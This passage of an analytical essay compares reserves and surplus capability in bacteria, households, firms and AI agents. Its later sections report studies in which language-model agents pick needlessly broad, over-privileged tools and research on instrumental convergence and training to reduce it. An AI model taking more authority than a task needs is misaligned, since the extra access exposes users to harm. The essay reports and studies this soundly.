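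Cooper's dissertation reports this kind of test for the sugar ribose. All twelve populations lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations, and mutants that differed from their parents only in this loss competed slightly better in glucose. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) supplied *E. coli* with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In under 2,000 generations, almost every population contained bacteria that could no longer make some amino acids, and D'Souza and Kost concluded that selection strongly favoured the loss. *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations* describes a similar test of much larger losses, in which long stretches of DNA were cut out of unevolved bacteria to imitate deletions that had appeared during evolution. Such deletions were generally beneficial in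 the environments where they had arisen.

Losing an ability can therefore be beneficial, but this doesn't seem to be the usual result of a mutation. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (Sane, Miranda and Agashe, 2018) examined 80 single mutations that arose in *E. coli* under weak selection. Only 11 percent helped the cell on one food and harmed it on another.

Other abilities declined without a clear cause. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that Lenski's populations, which had not been exposed to antibiotics for 50,000 generations, had mostly become more sensitive to them. Increases in sensitivity were ten times as common as increases in resistance. This shows that unused protection tends to decline, but either explanation could account for it.

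We can't infer anything about an agent's incentives from a capability it loses through neglect. If the repair robot forgets a weld because it never practises it, the robot has become more specialized without gaining anything. A robot with perfect memory would keep the skill while working in the same building. Lenski's bacteria lost abilities through both neglect and trade-offs, but only the trade-offs support the claim that familiarity gives an agent a reason to give up surplus capability.

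Conditions in the flasks also varied more than one might expect. The bacteria use up the glucose within a few hours of each transfer and have none until the next day. They release acetate, which other cells can eat, and dying cells spill their contents. Growth on acetate was the most widespread improvement by generation 20,000. In one population, a second type of cell has survived for tens of thousands of generations, partly by feeding on what the first type leaves behind. Some abilities that looked like surplus had therefore become useful, because the bacteria had changed their own environment.

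### Proteins that a cell makes but does not use

A cell uses few resources to keep a gene it never reads, but making proteins takes material and energy that could go into growth. O'Brien, Utrilla and Palsson (2016), in *Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs*, estimated how much of the protein in *E. coli* goes to waste. They used a computer model of the cell to work out which proteins it needs in each of 16 environments, then compared the results with measurements of the proteins it makes. In some environments, nearly half of the protein by mass had no use. Once they included both unused protein and protein working below capacity, their model explained more than 95 percent of the differences in growth rate.

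Selection in a constant environment reduces this waste. O'Brien and colleagues examined strains that had evolved in glucose until their growth rate rose from 0.7 to about 1.0 per hour. All but one devoted a smaller share of their gene activity to proteins they did not need, and the exception compensated by getting more work out of the proteins it used. These are estimates from gene activity, not direct measurements of protein, but they suggest why the bacteria in Lenski's flasks could keep so many old abilities. A cell can avoid most of the burden of an ability by keeping the gene but making less of the protein.

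Some unused protein is worth making because conditions may improve suddenly. *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments* (Mori, Schink and colleagues, 2017) examines ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins. When *E. coli* grows slowly, as many as 80 percent of its ribosomes are idle. The idle ribosomes slow steady growth, but they can start work as soon as rich food arrives.

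Let r be the growth rate per hour that these spare ribosomes make possible at once. In Mori and colleagues' model, a starving cell that meets the best possible food starts to grow at rate r and speeds up towards 2.9 − r, where 2.9 is the highest rate a cell could reach without any spare ribosomes. If the food lasts for T hours, the cells' mass grows by a factor of

1 + r/(2.9 − r) × (e^((2.9 − r)T) − 1).

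A larger r gives a faster start but a lower top speed. Setting the slope of this expression to zero shows that, unless the feast is very short, the best reserve satisfies r(2.9 − r) ≈ 2.9/T, which gives these values:

| Length of the feast | Best reserve r |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.63 |
| 3 hours | 0.38 |
| 6 hours | 0.18 |
| 10 hours | 0.10 |

Mori and colleagues put the actual reserve at about 0.43, which by this formula is best for feasts of about 2.7 hours. Cells with this reserve end up with 3.6 times the mass of cells with a tenth of it after a three-hour feast, but only about a quarter of their mass after a ten-hour feast. The larger reserve can therefore become a serious burden when good conditions last.

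In ten experiments, Mori and colleagues moved bacteria from poor food to rich food, and growth immediately jumped by roughly the amount predicted from the number of ribosomes before the move. This confirms how the ribosome reserve works but doesn't prove that selection set its size for this purpose. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, a review, also describes the reserve as useful but attributes it to leaky genes, which keep making ribosome parts when the cell doesn't immediately need them.

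Spare ribosomes would be useful even if nutrients arrived at the same hour every day, because ribosomes take time to make. But a cell that could anticipate the hour would only need to build them shortly beforehand. Bacteria get no warning, like the starlings without a reliable cue, so they carry the spare ribosomes all the time.

### Households with uncertain incomes

Households can learn about their own prospects, and savings are a reserve they can use for almost anything. Carroll and Samwick (1997), in *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth*, used a long-running survey of American families and found that people with more uncertain incomes tend to have more wealth. But wealth responded less to uncertainty about permanent income, the level a person's income returns to after temporary ups and downs, than it should if people are patient enough to start saving for retirement early in life. Carroll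 and Samwick concluded that people behave for most of their working lives like the impatient savers described earlier, who hold a limited buffer against shocks in the near future.

Fulford (2015), in *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution*, was more sceptical about the same motive. Both findings can be right, because wealth may rise with income risk and still depend mostly on other things. Households also save against broken boilers and medical bills, so they may need reserves even if income risk has little effect on their saving.

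Income that looks uncertain to an economist may not be uncertain to the household. Suppose two workers' incomes vary equally from year to year. One is a builder who never knows when the next contract will come. The other is a teacher who takes every fourth year off and plans for it. The builder needs a reserve, but the teacher's savings are already committed to the year off, so they are not surplus. Economists who measure risk only by the size of the swings will treat both workers as facing the same risk and will underestimate how strongly real uncertainty affects saving. Guvenen's finding that workers can partly predict their own income growth suggests this problem is common.

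People's choice of jobs can bias the comparison too. Those who choose risky work may worry less about risk than others do and so save less against any given danger, which again makes the comparison understate the precautionary motive. But if they have more savings because rich parents allowed them to take a risky job, the comparison will overstate it.

Carroll and Samwick's result supports the view that people hold larger reserves against larger risks. But it compares households with different risks rather than following one household as it learns, so it doesn't show that people reduce their reserves once they know their risks better. Following people as they age would not be enough either, because a worker of fifty knows more about their career than a worker of twenty-five but is also closer to retirement. Saving for retirement can increase a worker's total wealth even while the part held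 against risk shrinks.

### Firms and their cash

Firms have a similar motive to hold cash. In 1999 the economists Tim Opler, Lee Pinkowitz, René Stulz and Rohan Williamson found that, between 1971 and 1994, publicly traded US firms held relatively more cash if they had riskier cash flows and better opportunities for growth. Large firms and those with high credit ratings held less, presumably because they could raise money quickly when they needed it, just as a short lead time for spare parts reduces the need to stock them.

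Firms that did well also built up more cash than was best for shareholders under the economists' model. Success can therefore increase a firm's cash even if it gives managers no new reason to fear a shortage. A firm that has learned its business well is more likely to succeed, so its cash could grow as its uncertainty falls.

In 2009 Stulz, with Thomas Bates and Kathleen Kahle, found that the average ratio of cash to assets at US industrial firms had more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. Riskier cash flows were one cause, and firms also held less inventory and spent more on research. Part of the change was a move from specific reserves to general ones, since finished goods protect against a rise in demand for those goods, while cash can pay for almost anything. The rise shows that decades of business experience need not reduce reserves if risks are growing.

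Neither study measured how much managers had learned. A firm's age is an unreliable substitute because older firms also tend to be larger and to borrow more easily, and both would lower their need for cash even if they had learned nothing. Failure adds a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all new firms hold 10 units of cash and half hold 30, so the average is 20. If 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second go bankrupt, the survivors hold 22 on average, though no firm has changed its holdings. This selection effect could cancel out a real reduction by managers who had learned that they needed less.

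A better test would compare firms of similar size, age and credit rating that face the same market but have different amounts of information about it. For example, researchers could give some shops in a group of similar ones an accurate forecast of next year's demand, then see whether they hold less cash than the rest. The shops without the forecast would be comparable to the starlings whose green bowls gave them no information.

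## Evidence from AI agents and the conditions they are deployed in

A forecast experiment like the one for shops would be easier to run with AI agents, because a researcher can put a hundred copies of one agent in the same simulated shop and erase what any of them has learned. How far the results would apply outside the laboratory depends on whether deployed agents work in settled environments and remember anything about them.

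### Short jobs and open-ended ones

An AI agent here means a language model that takes actions, such as running code or buying things, as well as writing text. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* lists several such products from autumn 2026, including Microsoft's Autopilot and always-on personal assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

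Other agents work for long stretches on jobs that end. Coding agents at Monks, part of the advertising group S4 Capital, have run unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Staff first write the software's requirements, and the agents check their work against them. The environment is fairly stable because the goal stays fixed and most of the work is on the company's own code.

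Runs of this length are unusual. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are very short on average, while the top 0.1 percent of agents run for more than an hour. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code is working on its own for longer. According to Darwin AI's summary of that study, the longest 0.1 percent of sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

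Spending data point to human supervision too. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 percent share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. A reader objected that customers' requests also arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that handled every request alone would produce the same pattern. This is a good objection, and we can't tell from the weekly totals which explanation is right.

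None of these durations is a horizon in the sense used so far. A coding agent that runs for two days and stops when the software works has no reason to prepare for next year. The "time horizon" that researchers often quote for AI models is different too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

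Personal assistants face a much more varied environment. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes an agent that returns online purchases, books plane tickets, tracks lost luggage and negotiates healthcare costs. The environment also changes in response to agents. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned them from making transactions for customers, so a method that worked last month may fail today. But this agent can call in a human assistant when a company blocks it. Because it can quickly get help with many skills it lacks, it has less reason to hold them in reserve.

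### What an agent keeps between tasks

An agent can become familiar with its environment only if something carries over from one task to the next. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, the computer scientist Richard Sutton complained that when language models talk to people, "the weights never change". Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. His interviewer replied that her assistant does learn memories about her. Both are right, since a system can store memories without changing its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, describes systems that now update their abilities through external memory and stored skills as well as through their weights.

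*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that written memories and documentation can give a model the information it needs, while gains in intelligence come only with the next model. In its example, a model can read a million tokens at once, and each task uses about half of that and leaves about 1,000 tokens of new notes. The notes from about 500 tasks fill the remaining space, after which the agent has to condense them, search them or discard some.

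Suppose an agent that stocks a shop faces the same fluctuating demand as the repair robot did for sealant, but sees only last week's sales each time it starts. It should hold a reserve of 28.3 units every week, as the robot did after a single observation. Its developers may know from 500 weeks of records that 20 would be enough, but the agent can't use that knowledge until they put it into its instructions, notes or training. Every copy of the agent should then cut its reserve immediately and at the same time.

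### The big world hypothesis

The persistence argument relies on change to keep an agent ignorant. Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 that an agent would stay ignorant even without change, because the world is always larger than the agent can model. They call this the big world hypothesis. As Sutton explained it in the interview, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents.
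2. No agent can therefore store a perfect model or a perfect way of acting, and its approximations will be severe.
3. The most useful approximation fits the part of the world that the agent is in now.
4. The agent will encounter other parts, so it has to keep learning.

Suppose the robot's building has ten wings. Each has 100 kinds of fault, all equally common and found in no other wing. The robot has room for 100 repair procedures and spends a month in each wing. If it never changes its procedures, they cover only a tenth of its repairs on average. If it spends the first week of each month replacing them with procedures for the new wing, it can handle every repair in the other three weeks, which is about three-quarters of the total. The robot then has to keep learning even though the building never changes.

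However, this robot holds no surplus procedures, because each one for another wing would displace one it needs now. It must keep a general ability to learn and access to manuals. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent in a big world has to take in, retain and discard the right information. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim that an agent remains ignorant of much of its environment much better than the claim that it accumulates surplus capability.

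A bigger memory would solve the robot's problem. With room for 1,000 procedures, it would know the building after ten months. For this reason, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, criticise earlier research for imposing limits on the agent's memory or computing power that can be arbitrary. They instead model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, which is its world, so the agent is smaller than its world however much capacity it has. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, gives a related reason. To model its environment fully, an agent that is part of that environment would have to model itself in every detail, and that model would be as big as the whole agent.

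Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning. But they give the agent a special objective, "interactivity", which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. An agent that only has to keep one vending machine full might reach a point where it gains nothing from further learning, because only a small part of an enormous world may affect its goal.

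In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung finds that the best way to learn depends on how large the problem is relative to the agent's memory. When the problem is much smaller than the memory, the best way to learn is almost Bayesian. In a big world, where the problem is large relative to memory, it can differ greatly from Bayesian learning, and even lasting overconfidence can be optimal. An agent with too little memory for its problem might therefore do best to act as though it were sure, which could lead it to hold less surplus capability than its ignorance would seem to require.

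Other critics doubt that the world is too big in practice. The interviewer pointed out to Javed and Sutton that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust their systems to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to correct the simulation whenever it failed to match reality, and that an agent should do this itself. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is true, an agent with broad enough training might cope with the real world without further learning.

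Even an agent that has to keep learning may be better off forgetting what it learned on earlier tasks. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on all its past tasks with one that starts afresh on each new task. Old knowledge speeds up early learning on a new task, but if it conflicts with that task, it also causes errors for as long as the task lasts. Suppose it prevents 50 errors at the start and then causes one extra error every two days. Keeping it reduces total errors on tasks shorter than 100 days and increases them on longer ones.

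Lanzillotta and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to retain everything when it gradually explores a large but stable world. When the world changes irreversibly, old data can hinder the agent. A larger world and a faster-changing one both leave an agent with more to learn, but they therefore have different effects on what it should keep. When tasks drifted at a controlled rate, a method that learned from a window of recent tasks did better than either extreme.

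### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can make a neural network worse at learning new things, and learning is the one general ability that an agent in a big world cannot do without. Researchers have known about this problem, called loss of plasticity, for more than two decades. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that it tends to appear after extended training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, periodically resets units that have become nearly inactive.

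Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

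At first, practice with other languages generally helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese. Later it began to hurt. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle on, and the 83-million model after the seventh. From these turning points, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that a model with P weights begins to lose plasticity after

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the loss by about 77 percent. With their unrounded exponent, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with seven billion, though both figures lie well outside the range they tested.

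Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Nothing suggests that the models gained from this loss, although it looks like what the familiarity argument predicts for a learner in a stable environment. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found more inactive units and larger weights in many of the networks, but no measure tracked the decline in all of them. The capacity to learn seems to disappear as a side effect of training, as Lenski's bacteria lost abilities through disuse.

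Developers may be able to prevent or repair a network's loss of the ability to learn. *FIRE* (2026) presents a method that partly resets a network's weights, and reports that it restored this ability without destroying too much of what the network had learned. Resetting all the weights worked badly in the same tests on language models. If an agent's weights stay fixed during deployment, the problem arises only when its developers train it again.

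### Agents that manage stock and cash

In several tests, researchers have given language models a reserve to manage. In *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), the economists Aldasoro and Desai asked ChatGPT's reasoning model to manage a bank's cash during a day of large payments. The bank could pay quickly and run low, or wait and keep more cash. Without special training, the model kept some cash in reserve as a precaution. Central Banking's *AI agents can manage liquidity, researchers find* reports that the model delayed two small payments in a simple first scenario. The model evidently responded to the risk of a shortage described in the prompt, but it had no history with the bank that could have changed its decisions.

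*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compares models with people in the newsvendor problem. People's orders varied a lot from round to round, while the models' orders stayed close to the best quantity. The models ordered less when the prompt told them to avoid risk and more when it told them to seek risk. This makes sense because a larger order can be riskier when papers may go unsold. In the standard form of the problem, players know the range of demand from the beginning and have little to learn, so the steady orders don't show that experience has no effect on a model.

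A clearer link between uncertainty and stock comes from a rule that a language model designed. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a shop that has to wait for deliveries and loses any sale it can't fill. The model's rule first estimates how much stock will remain when the next order arrives, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then orders as though the remaining stock were

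expected stock − g × standard deviation,

where g is a number that the researchers fit to each setting. If the shop expects 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, and g is 0.5, it orders as though only 35 would remain. The fitted g was positive in every setting, so more uncertainty always led to larger orders. Less uncertainty would lead to smaller ones, as the familiarity argument predicts. However, the sign came from fitting the rule for good performance, so it is evidence about the best policy more than about a model's inclinations.

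An agent can respond only to the uncertainty it recognises. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts models in charge of a company's finances. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, ran a forecast that projected $15 million in cash and quickly concluded that the risk was low, without looking at the financial documents that could have confirmed or contradicted the forecast. An observer who saw this agent run down its reserve might wrongly think that it knew the company well.

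Longer simulations address the question more directly. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a vending machine over a long period, and *AutoVend* (2026) mentions a sequel that lasts a simulated year, along with tests that use online shops and a supermarket. In the original Vending-Bench, each step was simple, but the models often got worse as the run went on. A long run can therefore give an agent more experience without making it more familiar with its business. If its stock shrank over the months, the agent might have learned how much customers buy, or it might have lost track of its orders.

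The scores don't help much either, because most of these tests judge an agent mainly by its total economic results. An agent can end the year with a large profit because it chose the right reserve or because demand happened to be high. *AIM-Bench* (2025) also measures shortages and stock turnover, across five supply chains with random demand and uncertain delivery times. Comparing those measures between early and late periods could show how much stock an agent held at each stage.

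In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data and services for a client. They estimated that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21.0 of every $100 and GPT-6 Luna $70.8. But they counted all the money spent on a failed payment task as waste, so a model that bought exactly what it needed and then failed would score badly. The figures measure how well agents spend, and we can't infer from them whether agents buy more than they need.

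### Agents that take more authority than they need

Permissions are a resource for software agents. An agent that can read every file has more options than one that can read only a calendar, and more ways to do damage. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use broad permissions when narrow ones would do. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Every tool could complete the task, but three gave the agent more authority than it needed. The agent had up to five turns, and the narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

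Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios while a narrow tool they had not tried was still available. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in about 3 percent and GPT-5.2 in about 10 percent. Newer models have since replaced both.

GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool far more often after narrow tools had failed. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures make an agent uncertain about what the narrow tools can do.

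An agent can reasonably become less sure of its environment after its tools fail. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that something has disabled all the narrow tools, and otherwise expects each to fail one time in five. After one failure, it should put the chance that they are all disabled at 21 percent, and after two failures at 57 percent. As that chance rises, a broad tool becomes more useful. Whether the agent should use that tool also depends on the harm its extra authority could do, most of which would fall on the user.

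An agent may ignore this harm because it doesn't know which tools are dangerous. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeats the 544 scenarios with eight models, adding each tool's level of authority and risk to its description. The added information cut the use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. The models learned the risks of that authority, not which demands they would face, so the result bears more on step 4 of the familiarity argument than on step 2.

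### Incentive or habit

An agent that follows an incentive gives up a reserve when the reason for it disappears, but one that has learned a habit in training may keep it. For example, *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares a language model's saving recommendations with those of an economic model of lifetime saving. The language model advised people to save as though they were unusually patient. When simulated workers lost their jobs and about half their income, it advised them to cut spending by a similar percentage. In the economic model, spending barely falls because people draw on the savings they built up for this purpose.

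The language model thus recommended that people save but did not recommend that they use their savings when they needed them. Its recommended saving rates were also often round numbers, with 31 percent being multiples of 10 percent. The model seems to follow rules of thumb, perhaps learned from human writing, since studies of real workers also find that they cut their spending after losing a job. A system with such rules might keep recommending the same reserve to someone whose income had become perfectly safe.

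Training can also change how much authority an agent takes, even when its environment stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that general safety training did not reliably reduce this. It made one Qwen model much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but raised its use of needlessly broad tools from 50 to 61 percent. Training aimed directly at such tool use reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B from 65 to 27 percent.

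Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained another small model to match its authority to each task. The rate of events in which it exceeded that authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 64 to 98 percent. Because it completed more tasks safely, the model can't simply have learned to avoid acting. But the results don't show whether it now weighs the harm of excess authority or has learned a better habit.

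*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of training. It uses 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, drawn from the means that agents will seek according to convergence arguments. Another model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a response that scores 0.5 or higher counts as convergent. This comparison can show how training changes what a model tends to write, but it doesn't show the effect of familiarity, because later versions are no more familiar with the environment where they will be deployed.

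No published test appears to vary only an agent's familiarity with its environment. Researchers could build one from existing shop simulations. Suppose an agent waits 12 weeks for deliveries, demand is as noisy as the robot's sealant use, and the agent aims for a reserve of two standard deviations. It should then hold the following amounts, based on the earlier formulas.

| Simulated shop | Reserve after 4 weeks | Reserve after 48 weeks |
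|---|---|---|
| Steady demand, agent keeps all its records | 139 | 77 |
| Steady demand, agent keeps only the last 4 weeks | 139 | 139 |
| Drifting demand, agent keeps all its records | 149 | 113 |

An agent that followed the incentive would cut its reserve by 44 percent in the first shop, not at all in the second, and by 24 percent in the third. An agent with a fixed habit would hold about the same reserve in all three shops throughout. The researchers could then make deliveries instant and tell the agent so. It would no longer need a reserve, so any reserve it still ordered would measure the strength of the habit.
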